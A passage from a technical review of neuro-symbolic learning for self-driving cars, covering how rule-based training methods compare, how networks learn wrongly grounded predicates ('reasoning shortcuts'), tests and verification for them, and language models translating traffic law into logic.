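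Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that this bias comes from training only on scenes that satisfy the requirement. They used handwritten ones and zeros to represent lights that were on or off, and included scenes with both lights on. A single network with one output per combination showed the winner-take-all effect, but two independent networks trained with DeepProbLog showed no such bias. Their reply seems right for that experiment, but it gives little reason to expect the same result with dashcam images, because each of the two networks received only the picture of its own light and so could not learn to respond to the other light.

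### Semantic loss: a penalty during training

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same sum to define a loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules. For a "stop" image, the first pair of probabilities above gives a loss of −ln 0.92, or 0.08, and the second gives −ln 0.72, or 0.33. Engineers multiply this loss by a chosen weight and add it to the network's ordinary loss.

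The penalty's derivatives favour the same predicates as DeepProbLog's, so it also trains `red_light` on the pedestrian. The main difference is that engineers can discard the rules and the circuit after training, because the network predicts the action itself. This saves memory and time in the car, but nothing then forces the action to agree with the predicates.

Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a small grid, using 1,600 examples in all. Without the penalty, only 7% of its answers were valid paths. With it, 70% were valid, a large improvement that still left 30% invalid. The share of completely correct answers rose from 6% to 29%.

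Semantic loss works only with a fixed list of true-or-false variables, while DeepProbLog accepts rules about "any pedestrian", as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains. An engineer using semantic loss would have to set a maximum number of pedestrians and write out the rule for each one separately.

### Logic Tensor Networks: degrees of truth

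Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, avoid the sum by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Arithmetic operations replace "and", "or" and "not", and training raises the degree to which the rules are true. Fuzzy logic has several versions of "or", which give different results for the image with `red_light` at 0.6 and `pedestrian` at 0.3:

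| Version of "a or b" | Truth of "red light or pedestrian" | Derivative for `red_light` | Derivative for `pedestrian` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: a + b − ab | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gödel: the larger of a and b | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz: a + b, at most 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Logic Tensor Networks use the product version by default, which matches DeepProbLog here. The Gödel version would train only the wrong predicate. The Łukasiewicz version treats both predicates equally, but once their truth values add up to 1, the rule counts as fully satisfied and training stops.

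Fuzzy logic takes little compute, but the result can depend on how a rule is worded. "Red light, or no red light and a pedestrian" means the same as "red light or pedestrian". But if the network assigns 0.6 to a red light and 0.3 to a pedestrian, product fuzzy logic gives the first wording a truth value of 0.6 + 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.65, and the second 0.72. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of one requirement and could not get a useful training signal from either. Marconato and colleagues add that Logic Tensor Networks are more likely than the probabilistic methods to get stuck in poor solutions.

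### Abductive learning: guessing the missing labels

*Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) introduced abductive learning, which works backwards from the recorded action. The network first predicts a definite value for each predicate. If these values don't lead to the recorded action, a reasoning program searches for the closest set of values that does. The network then trains on these inferred values, called pseudo-labels, as if a person had supplied them, and the cycle repeats.

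Suppose the network gives `red_light` a probability of 0.4 and `pedestrian` 0.3 for the image with only a pedestrian. Both round to false, which means "go", but the driver stopped. Setting either predicate to true would resolve the contradiction, and a program that picks the more probable change sets `red_light` to true. With the earlier values of 0.6 and 0.3, `red_light` already rounds to true, which is consistent with the stop, so the program changes nothing. In both cases the network then trains on "red light, no pedestrian". This signal is worse than DeepProbLog's, which also raised `pedestrian` for that image.

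*Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that later rounds can reinforce a wrong choice of this kind. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, analysed a version that averages over all consistent sets of values instead of picking one. They found that its training signal is equivalent to that of semantic loss. They also proved that training can settle on wrong predicates even when only the correct ones satisfy all the constraints.

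They also show that if any two consistent sets differ in at least two predicates, and the network gives more than half of its probability to consistent sets, further training under their assumptions cannot change which set it has chosen. This result does not cover the stop rule, because "red light only" and "red light and pedestrian" differ in one predicate. However, once `red_light` reaches 1, the derivative for `pedestrian` is zero, so a "stop" image no longer teaches the network anything about pedestrians.

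The method's main advantage is that the reasoning program needs no derivatives, so engineers can use an ordinary solver and keep the exact meaning of the rules. Its drawback is the search, which the 2018 paper itself described as naive and needing to be more efficient.

A longer recording can narrow the search for pseudo-labels. *Learning for Long-Horizon Planning via Neuro-Symbolic Abductive Imitation* (2024) infers them from whole demonstrations of a task, knowing that the goal holds at the end and that some steps must come before others. A driving system could perhaps use the moment when a waiting car sets off, since every predicate in the stop rule should be false by then.

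### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Does the action always follow the rules? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Yes | A sum that can grow exponentially, in training and in use |
| Semantic loss | No | The same sum, in training only |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Not always | Results that depend on how the rules are written |
| Abductive learning | Yes | A search for pseudo-labels, which may be wrong |

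"Yes" here means only that the action agrees with the predicates the network has produced, whether or not those match the scene.

### Adding requirements to training on ROAD-R

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies for the inconsistent predictions of their six networks on the ROAD videos. All six networks sometimes labelled the same traffic light as both red and green. The first remedy changed the training loss by adding a fuzzy-logic penalty for breaking any of the 243 requirements. The second left training unchanged and used a solver to correct each inconsistent set of predicted labels. They applied three versions of each remedy and three combinations of the two to every network, then compared the 54 resulting models with the six originals.

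They scored the models by frame mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a model finds and labels the objects in each frame. The best original network scored as follows:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 |
| Łukasiewicz penalty in training | 31.78 |
| Correction afterwards, changing as few labels as possible | 30.56 |
| Correction afterwards, changing the least reliable labels first | 30.78 |
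| Penalty and reliability-based correction | 31.81 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the penalty, but the penalty never reduced the number of inconsistent predictions by much. Only the correction guaranteed consistency, and it added little delay because the solver took about a millisecond at most. The corrected labels can still be wrong, since changing "red and green" to "green" makes them consistent even if the light is red.

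The one-point gain is small and probably inflated, because Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each modified model. More importantly, the networks trained on human annotations of all 41 labels, so the experiment shows what rules can add to predicate supervision but does not test whether they can replace it.

Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) came closer to that question in a follow-up, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, but first had to solve a memory problem. The network proposes tens of thousands of boxes per frame, and the standard calculation compares every box with every requirement and every label. They estimated that this would take over 100 GiB of memory, more than any graphics processor had at the time. Since most requirements mention only two labels, they skipped the irrelevant labels and reduced memory use to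 below 25 GiB.

They then trained the best network with different shares of the annotations:

| Share of annotations | No penalty | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

The penalty helped most when annotations were scarce. With 10% of the annotations, the Gödel version did almost as well as the plain network did with 20%. When Stoian and colleagues also applied the product penalty to another 10% of the videos, which had no annotations, after a period of ordinary training, the score rose to 27.24, slightly above the plain network's score with 20%. In these cases, adding the rules helped about as much as doubling the annotations. Small differences in the table mean little, since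 the plain network did slightly worse with all the annotations than with three quarters of them.

Marconato and colleagues describe newer versions of the correction step, including network layers such as CCN+ (2024), that build in the requirements so that the network's outputs always satisfy them.

### Rules inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties, so a car that learns this way will crash many times. The lane-change filter of Sharifi and colleagues was meant to prevent these crashes. Its rules, written in the logic language Prolog, allowed the car to move left, for example, only if there was a lane there and no vehicle in the way. Other rules controlled the speed.

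They trained one car with this filter and one without it, for 1,500 drives of up to 840 metres among recorded motorway traffic. The car with the filter never crashed or left the road during training, and its rewards settled after about 500 drives, compared with 970 for the other car. Sharifi and colleagues then switched the filter off and tested both cars on 50 drives in each direction of the motorway:

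| | Training direction, without rules | Training direction, with rules | Opposite direction, without rules | Opposite direction, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Left the road | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Lane changes | 204 | 43 | 115 | 38 |

The network had evidently learned safer driving from the rules, since it still drove that way with the filter off. The small difference in collisions in the opposite direction is misleading, because the car without rules left the road in 33 of its 50 drives, which gave it less time to hit anything. According to Sharifi and colleagues, the car trained with rules could not have avoided most of its remaining collisions, because the recorded vehicles could not react to it.

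The car received exact distances instead of sensor data, so the experiment supports using rules to make learning safer but provides no evidence that rules can be used to train a network to recognise anything.

Dagda and colleagues (2026) later trained a camera-based model with a rule checker that scores actions instead of removing them, so the model can learn that an illegal action is bad. A filter like Sharifi's stops the car from trying an unsafe lane change during training, so the car never receives the penalty for it.

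## Testing whether the predicates mean what their names say

A network trained through the rules can learn to report a red light whenever an image contains a pedestrian. The car then stops for every pedestrian, which is the right action and follows from the rules, but `red_light` is wrongly grounded. An engineer cannot find this error, called a reasoning shortcut, by checking only the car's actions, because they are all correct.

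### Different predicates, same actions

Under the simplified rule "stop if `red_light` or `pedestrian`", three networks with different predicates can all make the car behave correctly:

| Scene | Correct network reports | Merging network reports | Swapping network reports | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light only | `red_light` | `red_light` | `pedestrian` | Stop |
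| Pedestrian only | `pedestrian` | `red_light` | `red_light` | Stop |
| Both | Both | `red_light` | Both | Stop |

More images do not help, because every new image belongs to one of these four rows, and all three networks already choose the correct action for it. In their 2026 review, Marconato and colleagues state the general result that a system achieves the best possible training score if and only if its actions match the recorded ones. So if several combinations of predicates lead to the same action, action labels alone cannot identify the correct predicates, even with unlimited data and perfect rules.

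Experiments confirm that training ends in such states. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to determine whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, and to add two handwritten digits. The data for both tasks contained every possible combination. For each task and method, they collected 30 networks with nearly perfect training scores. On the bits, every network had learned a shortcut, whether it was trained with DeepProbLog, semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks. On the digits, 97% had done so with DeepProbLog, 83% with semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. Unlike in the original DeepProbLog test, one network received both digits together, so it could, for example, swap them without changing the sum.

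### Counting the mappings that fit

A network's predicates can be described as a mapping α, which assigns to each true combination g the combination that the network reports. If β stands for the action that the rules assign to a combination, the number of mappings that fit the training data is

Σ over all α of **1**{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data }

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the mappings that give the right action every time. One of them is the correct mapping and the rest are shortcuts.

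Suppose the data contain every combination and the network can learn any mapping. If n combinations lead to a given action, the network can report each of them as any of the n without changing the action, so there are nⁿ possible mappings for that action. Multiplying these numbers over all the actions gives the total.

With two predicates, one combination of values leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings fit, and 26 of those are wrong. The full example rule has three predicates, and only one of their eight combinations permits "go", so 1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings fit, and all but one are wrong. Adding a fourth condition with "or" would raise the number that fit to 15¹⁵ (about 4 × 10¹⁷).

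Training favours some mappings over others, for instance because of the network's starting values, so 26 wrong mappings out of 27 do not mean a 96% chance of a shortcut. But if the count is one, so that only the correct mapping remains, Marconato and colleagues report a proof that a perfect training score guarantees correct predicates for the common probabilistic methods.

The proof assumes that the image always determines the true value of every predicate. This assumption is often false for dashcam images, for instance when a parked van hides a pedestrian.

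The "stop" label causes most of the ambiguity. If the car recorded a different response for each combination, every n would be 1 and only the correct mapping would fit. Another measure, knowledge complexity, is the average number of combinations that an action label rules out. For the three-predicate rule, "go" rules out seven of the eight combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is 4 if half the images are labelled "stop". Each label would identify a single combination only if the average were 7. The review cites a theorem that, below this maximum, an unrestricted network can get every action right while making arbitrarily large errors on predicates.

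### Processing objects separately

The number of possible mappings falls from 256 to 16 if each predicate can depend only on the object it names. `red_light` then depends only on the traffic light and `pedestrian` only on the pedestrian, so each predicate has four possible behaviours: correct, reversed, always true or always false.

A scene with neither object requires "go", so both predicates must be false. A scene with only a red light requires "stop", so `red_light` must be true. The same argument applies to a lone pedestrian, so only the correct mapping remains. When Marconato and colleagues separated the inputs in this way, the share of networks with shortcuts dropped to zero in both small tasks.

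A network needs the right training data to learn the intended predicates. If every pedestrian in the training images crosses in front of a red light, a network that never reports `pedestrian` can also fit the data. In a similar case in the 2023 paper, the networks processed digits separately but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, always two even digits or two odd ones. Forty-nine mappings fit these sums. Networks trained with semantic loss scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

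Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, provide a program, countrss, that counts shortcuts before training. It assumes that each predicate responds to only one condition in the scene, though possibly the wrong one. For a rule that requires three conditions at once, they found six mappings with complete data, one for each way to assign the three names to the three conditions.

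The three-predicate stop rule is the same problem with true and false swapped, so six mappings also fit it, the correct one and five that permute the names. With a single training image, 48 mappings would fit if the image were labelled "go" and 336 if it were labelled "stop".

To process the objects in a dashcam image separately, engineers first have to cut out each one, using either boxes drawn by people or a detector, which makes its own mistakes. A detector that can tell a traffic light from a pedestrian has usually learned to do so from human annotations too. Processing objects separately therefore reduces the need for predicate supervision partly by relying on annotations that others have already made. This is sensible for a carmaker, but it weakens the claim that the system learned the predicates from the rules and action labels.

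### When the fault becomes dangerous

Suppose engineers reuse the merging network in an ambulance and add a rule that an emergency vehicle may pass a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. When a woman is crossing, the network sets `red_light` to true and `pedestrian` to false, as it always has. The vehicle would have stopped under the ordinary rule, but the emergency rule makes it drive on. The new rule is sensible and the engine applies it correctly, but the network has the same fault it had during thousands of safe stops.

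Defenders of these systems can argue that shortcuts cause no problem until the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues largely agree, writing that shortcuts are "not an issue" where the only goal is accurate actions that obey the rules, because the actions are still correct on scenes like those in training.

The reply is right about a car whose rules and surroundings never change, but engineers wanted written rules largely so that they could change them. A shortcut also makes the record of a decision unreliable, because the log can show a red light as the reason for a stop when there was no red light. The reply also depends on the car meeting only scenes like those in training, which is a hard condition to meet on public roads.

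Researchers cannot use BDD-OIA, the main set of real dashcam images for this research, to generate scenes for new rules. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built SDD-OIA, a synthetic replacement made of rendered traffic scenes, and ran the ambulance test on it. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases reported) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

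| Method | Actions, usual rules | Predicates | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Both systems got worse, by 0.18 and 0.10, when only the rules and the scenes changed. Shortcuts are one probable cause, but predicates that are merely unreliable would also do more harm under some rules than others, and the experiment has no comparison with a network whose predicates are correctly grounded. The drops therefore measure the effect of poor predicates in general.

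### Experiments on dashcam images

Xu, Yang and colleagues introduced the BDD-OIA dataset in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They selected 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets from a larger collection and paid online workers to annotate them. Each clip has labels for four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, left and right) and 21 explanations, such as a red light or a clear road. Several actions may be possible at once. Later researchers treated the explanations as predicates and wrote rules connecting them to the actions. For example, a red light, a traffic sign or an obstacle requires a stop, and a car that must stop cannot also move forward.

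The number of mappings that fit these rules has 904 digits. Marconato and colleagues give it as a product of powers, the largest of which is 280²⁸⁰, because 280 combinations of predicates lead to "stop". The count assumes that the network is unrestricted within each group of predicates and that the data contain every combination. Real data contain far fewer combinations, so even more mappings fit.

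They then trained DeepProbLog on the images, with and without additional help. These scores are F1 multiplied by 100, averaged over ten runs:

| Training | Actions | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and predicate supervision | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All three | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Predicate supervision only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

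The entropy penalty discourages the network from using the same few predicates all the time.

When trained only on action labels, the network was best or nearly best at choosing actions but worst at recognising the predicates that supposedly justified them. For some actions, it reported the same combination of predicates regardless of what was in the scene. Adding predicate supervision raised the predicate score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3.

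A fair standard for the score of 39.4 is about 60, the most that full supervision achieved, rather than 100. The rules barely improved the predicates once people had annotated them, since removing the action labels lowered the predicate score only from 60.5 to 60.3. Training through the rules helped more with actions, adding over three points.

Better predicates led to worse actions, probably in part because of the annotations. In many images labelled as permitting a left turn, the annotators had marked none of the predicates that the rules require for it, so a network that reproduced the annotations perfectly would get the left turn wrong. A network could get it right if it were free to give the predicates other meanings.

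### Annotations that record reasons

A more basic problem with using the BDD-OIA annotations for this test is that `pedestrian` is labelled true only when a pedestrian was a reason to stop, not whenever one is present. Xu and colleagues intended this because they wanted a system to attend only to what they call action-inducing objects, and they point out that most drivers pay little attention to people on the pavement. The problem arises when others use the labels as a record of what is in the scene. Bortolotti and colleagues, for example, describe the 21 predicates as indicating the presence of obstacles on the road.

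The label counts show how much these two meanings differ. The clips were chosen to contain at least five pedestrians or cyclists, and the images average eight pedestrians each. Yet the published table lists only 163 labels for a person as an obstacle. It also lists 5,255 for riders and 233 for cars, which is implausible enough that the rows may be in the wrong order. Even if the 5,255 labels belong to pedestrians, they cover less than a quarter of the clips.

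A perfect pedestrian detector would therefore fail a test on these labels. Suppose, for simplicity, that every image contains a pedestrian but annotators marked one in only 23% of the images. The detector correctly reports a pedestrian in every image, but the test counts its detections in the other 77% as errors. Its measured recall is 1, its precision 0.23 and its F1 about 0.37.

Training on such labels also builds the action into the predicate. The network learns something like "a pedestrian for whom the car should stop", so the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian" adds very little. Engineers could not safely reuse this predicate in a rule about slowing down near people on the pavement, because the annotators left those people out.

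This kind of label is still somewhat useful for the example rule, because `pedestrian_waiting` is also meant to identify people who are relevant to the car's driving. But each annotator decided who was relevant, when the law and a written definition should determine that.

The dataset also contains duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes removing them, which left 11,300 images, about half of the original number. Some of the predicate errors in the 2023 experiments may therefore come from wrong labels. Wrong labels do not as easily explain the large gap between training with and without predicate supervision, although supervision also teaches a network the annotators' habits, and matching those habits raises its test score.

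### Learning from 126 annotated images

Annotating every image is expensive, so Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, designed a method to work with only a few annotations. It converts each image into an embedding and averages the embeddings of the annotated examples of each predicate value to obtain a prototype. It then classifies a new image by its distance to the prototypes. Training adjusts the embeddings using both the rules and these distances, which makes it harder for the model to give an unannotated image a meaning that satisfies the rules but resembles none of the examples.

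With one annotated image per digit, this raised DeepProbLog's predicate F1 from 0.04 to 0.96 on the task with even and odd digits. On BDD-OIA, they annotated 126 images with all 21 predicates:

| Method | Predicate F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| DeepProbLog, first trained on the 126 images | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| DeepProbLog with prototypes | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Collapse measures how much a network merges different scenes into the same few combinations of predicates, so lower is better. The fall from 0.82 to 0.35 is large compared with the variation between runs. The rise in F1 is not large compared with its standard deviation, which was 0.13 for plain DeepProbLog and 0.15 with prototypes. An F1 of 0.16 is too low for use in a car.

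The theory behind the method assumes that images with the same predicate value cluster together. This is plausible for handwritten sevens but probably false for street scenes that share only a solid line on the left.

The 16 points achieved with 126 annotated images in this study can't be compared directly with the 60.5 achieved with full supervision in the 2023 study. Plain DeepProbLog, trained without any annotated predicates, scored 39.4 in the 2023 study and 0.08, or 8 out of 100, in this one. These scores differ by a factor of five for nominally the same method on the same dataset, so the two studies must have differed in the network, the training or the scoring.

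The averaging method alone could explain a gap this large. Suppose a predicate is true in 2% of images and the network always outputs false. F1 is then 0 for the true cases and 0.99 for the false cases. A study that averages the two would report about 50%, while a study that counts only the true cases would report 0%. It is therefore safe to compare scores only within each study.

### Which remedies have worked

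In July 2026, Marconato and colleagues compared ten remedies across published experiments. None of the four tried on BDD-OIA prevented all shortcuts:

| Remedy | What it adds to training | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate supervision | Human annotations | Shortcuts remained |
| Prototypes | A few annotated examples | Shortcuts remained |
| Abductive supervision | Labels inferred from the actions | Shortcuts remained |
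| Entropy penalty | Pressure to use many combinations | Shortcuts remained |
| Knowledge editing | Extra rules | Not tested |
| Multi-task learning | Other tasks that use the same predicates | Not tested |
| Separate processing | A separate input for each object | Not tested |
| Reconstruction | Pressure to keep enough information to redraw the image | Not tested |
| Smoothing | A limit on how certain the network can be | Not tested |
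| Contrastive learning | Pressure to treat altered copies of an image alike | Not tested |

Predicate supervision clearly reduced shortcuts, but preventing *all* of them is a strict standard. Supervision can still fail because a flexible network may fit the annotated combinations of predicate values and get the others wrong, and the number of combinations doubles with each added predicate. The faulty annotations probably also contributed. On simpler tasks with digits and geometric shapes, both predicate supervision and prototypes prevented all shortcuts.

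Two of the untested remedies change the rules or the tasks, and the counting formula gives some idea of how much they could help. Knowledge editing might add the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever someone crosses under a green light, provided it recognises the green light. For the predicates `red_light`, `green_light` and `pedestrian`, an unrestricted network has 5,184 mappings that fit the stop rule on realistic scenes. The extra rule cuts this to 1,024, of which 1,023 are shortcuts.

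Multi-task learning looks more promising for the example rule. Suppose the training data also included emergency drives, in which a driver stops for pedestrians but ignores red lights, and the network had to use the same predicates for both kinds of drive. A red light alone would lead to "stop" under one rule and "go" under the other, while a pedestrian would lead to "stop" under both. The number of mappings that fit falls from 27 to 1 × 1 × 2² = 4, and `pedestrian` is correct in all four. The network could still be wrong about whether the light is red, but only when a pedestrian is present. This would remove the danger in the ambulance example, but it would require recording enough emergency drives.

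The remedies that need no annotations or extra tasks seem weaker on real images. Training a network to reconstruct its input, for instance, prevents it from merging pedestrians with red lights, because the merged predicate would not specify which of them to redraw. But a network that swaps the two loses no information, so it can still reconstruct the image. Reconstructing a whole street scene is also much harder than reconstructing a digit.

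### A test procedure

Since no remedy is reliable, engineers have to test for shortcuts. They can start before training by counting the mappings that fit the planned rules and data. If the count is well above one, they can look for a missing kind of scene, such as a pedestrian without a red light, while it is still easy to collect. The countrss program counts the mappings for small problems, but it does not support BDD-OIA. Marconato and colleagues describe a newer procedure, based on answer set programming, that determines whether any shortcut exists instead of estimating how many.

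After training, the engineers need a set of images in which people have marked what is present, whether or not it affected the driving. This set can be much smaller than a training set. It is better to select images that separate the predicates, especially pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians, than to choose images at random. If someone is waiting to cross in 2% of images, 1,000 random images contain about 20 examples. The merging network from the first table reports `red_light` for every lone pedestrian, so a few dozen images of lone pedestrians would reveal the error.

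The engineers should compute F1 for each predicate, because an average over 21 predicates can hide a complete failure on one. They can also compute collapse, which is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible combinations and p is the number the network outputs. The merging network outputs two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapping network outputs all four, so its collapse is 0, but its predicates are wrong in two of the four scenes. Low collapse therefore doesn't show that the grounding is correct.

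Where annotations are scarce, engineers can train several networks from different starting values and compare their predicates. Given an image of a lone pedestrian, one network may report `red_light` with near certainty while another reports `pedestrian`. Both predicates make the car stop, but the disagreement shows that the action labels were not enough to determine which one is right. A method called bears builds such groups of networks and averages their outputs, so that the result is uncertain only where the networks disagree.

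A single network rarely gives this warning. If it treats the predicates as independent and assigns 0.5 to each, the probability of "stop" is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so training pushes the probability of one of them towards 1. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks of the same design may all learn the same shortcut.

The last test is to change the rules and check the actions, as in the ambulance experiment. The new rules should make the car respond differently to predicates that the old rules treated alike. The simplest choice is "Stop only if there is a pedestrian", because the car's action then directly shows the predicate's value. With either faulty network, the car would drive on when it encountered a lone pedestrian, so this test should be run in a simulator or on recorded images.

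A system that passes all of these tests can still have a shortcut that appears only in scenes the engineers did not test. But passing is much better evidence that the predicates mean what their names say than a high action score, which the merging and swapping networks would also achieve.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can offer more than testing because a proof covers every case its statement describes. An engineer might want to prove that the car always stops when a pedestrian is on the road. The rule engine is easy to check, since three predicates have only eight combinations of values. The hard part is defining "a pedestrian is on the road" in terms of the car's input.

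Neuro-symbolic verification uses a trained network as the definition of a predicate. The verifier converts the network and the property into logical formulas and checks whether they are compatible. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrongly grounded predicates change the meaning of whatever is proved.

The merging network is an extreme case because it never sets `pedestrian` to true. A proof that "whenever `pedestrian` is true, the car stops" would therefore succeed trivially, even if the car never stopped for anyone, since it covers only the network's predicate, not actual people.

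*Vehicle* (2024), by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, addresses a related difficulty called the embedding gap. Engineers state requirements in terms of the problem, such as metres from the edge of the road, but a network receives scaled numbers, and verification tools check statements about those numbers. If engineers translate the requirement by hand, they can easily prove something other than what it states.

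The Vehicle language lets users write the requirement and the conversion in one specification. A compiler then produces queries for the verifier, a loss function for training, and a version for a proof assistant, where the verification result can become part of a proof about the whole system. In the paper's example, a neural network steers a simple car along a straight road in a crosswind, and Vehicle connects the verified property of the network to a proof that the car stays on the road.

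This works because the formula for converting metres to scaled numbers is known. A BDD-OIA image consists of about 2.8 million numbers, and nobody can write a formula that determines from them whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross, which is why the car needs a network. Vehicle therefore connects a quantity to its encoding, but it does not ground a predicate in a camera image.

Engineers can instead start from images that people have annotated and prove that small changes to the pixels do not change the predicate's value. Such a proof does apply to real pedestrians, but only to the ones in those images, and only for changes that leave each image nearly the same.

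## Handing the interface work to language and vision-language models

In most of the systems described so far, people chose the predicates, wrote the code that computes them and translated the law into rules. Large language models can now do part of this work, and vision-language models (VLMs) can answer questions about camera images without extra training. Published measurements suggest that language models draft rules fairly well, but there is much less evidence about how reliably VLMs assign values to predicates.

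### Proposing a vocabulary

*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes how researchers obtain predicates for concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first predict named predicates and then classify the image using only those. If no vocabulary exists, the researchers ask a model like ChatGPT for descriptions that people can understand and that help distinguish the classes, such as "the object is round".

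Developers of driving systems have been more cautious. Dagda and colleagues compiled their vocabulary by analysing the Highway Code themselves. Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026), in *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, started from relations in earlier driving ontologies and kept a predicate only if a program could compute it from measurable evidence.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automated more of this step. For rules from Texas statutes, they sketched a vocabulary by hand, used a language model to expand it to nearly 200 predicates, and corrected the result. When a predicate was still missing, the model used different substitutes on different attempts. Without `pedestrian_waiting`, for example, a model might write `pedestrian_present` on one attempt and `pedestrian_crossing` on the next. The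 car would then stop for someone waiting at the kerb under one version of the rule but not the other.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a list of 60 predicates from earlier hand-written rules and letting it invent new ones when none fitted. The paper leaves the review of invented predicates to future work. An invented predicate is only a name until someone writes a procedure to compute it. Until then, a rule engine that treats unproved conditions as false would never apply a stopping rule that depends on that predicate.

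### Translating traffic law into logic

Zin and colleagues tested three ways of translating law into the logic language Prolog, using 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. In the first, people rewrote each rule in a restricted form of English before GPT-4.1 translated it. In the second, the model translated the ordinary wording. Both prompts included 19 worked examples. The third had no examples but instructed the model to work in four stages:

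1. Identify who must or may do what, and under which conditions.
2. Describe the road scene that the rule takes for granted.
3. Express the rule as predicates.
4. Write out the result in a fixed format.

Human assessors judged 11 of the 20 translations correct for the first method, 12 for the second and 15 for the third. This is weak evidence that the stages help. The second and third methods differed on only five rules, and the third was right on four of them. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models would probably do better with any of the prompts.

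All three methods failed on the only rule about pedestrians, which concerns what someone crossing the road may assume about oncoming traffic. The model tended to translate instructions like "Stop until the light turns green" as permanent prohibitions, partly because Prolog has no built-in notion of time. It also wrote a predicate for "safe distance" without specifying the distance. Chouai and colleagues took the distance from a United Nations regulation, which requires a gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 metres. A model could look up the same regulation, but someone would still have to decide that it is the right source.

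To check translations without a correct answer to compare them with, Amrollahi and colleagues had a model translate each rule into logic, the result back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. If they were not, a model diagnosed which of the three translations had gone wrong and tried to repair it.

The two versions agreed for 44.7% of 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and for 61.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After up to three rounds of repair, agreement rose to 85.3% with Claude. With GPT-5.2, it rose to 82.7% when GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own errors and to 90.7% when Claude diagnosed them.

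These are rates of agreement, which can be higher than the rates of correct translation. Suppose the model drops "or waiting to cross" from the example rule in the first translation. The English version then mentions only red lights and pedestrians who are crossing, the second logical version matches the first, and the check passes. A separate language model also compared the original rules with their English reconstructions. Among Claude's agreeing rules, it classified about 9% of the reconstructions as unrelated to the original or contradicting it. In total, 116 of the 150 rules, or 77%, passed both tests. The second test is also unreliable, and Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using any of the output in safety-critical systems without expert review.

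The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions, nested "and" and "or" conditions, or thresholds that depended on another quantity. The Chinese rule that lets cars turn right at a red light if they don't hinder anyone has two of these features.

Sometimes models disagree because the law is unclear. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models formalise ten provisions of European Union law, none about traffic. They then used a solver to list the cases in which any two versions gave different results. Versions with nearly the same structure still disagreed on many cases, and some disagreements matched disputes in the legal commentary.

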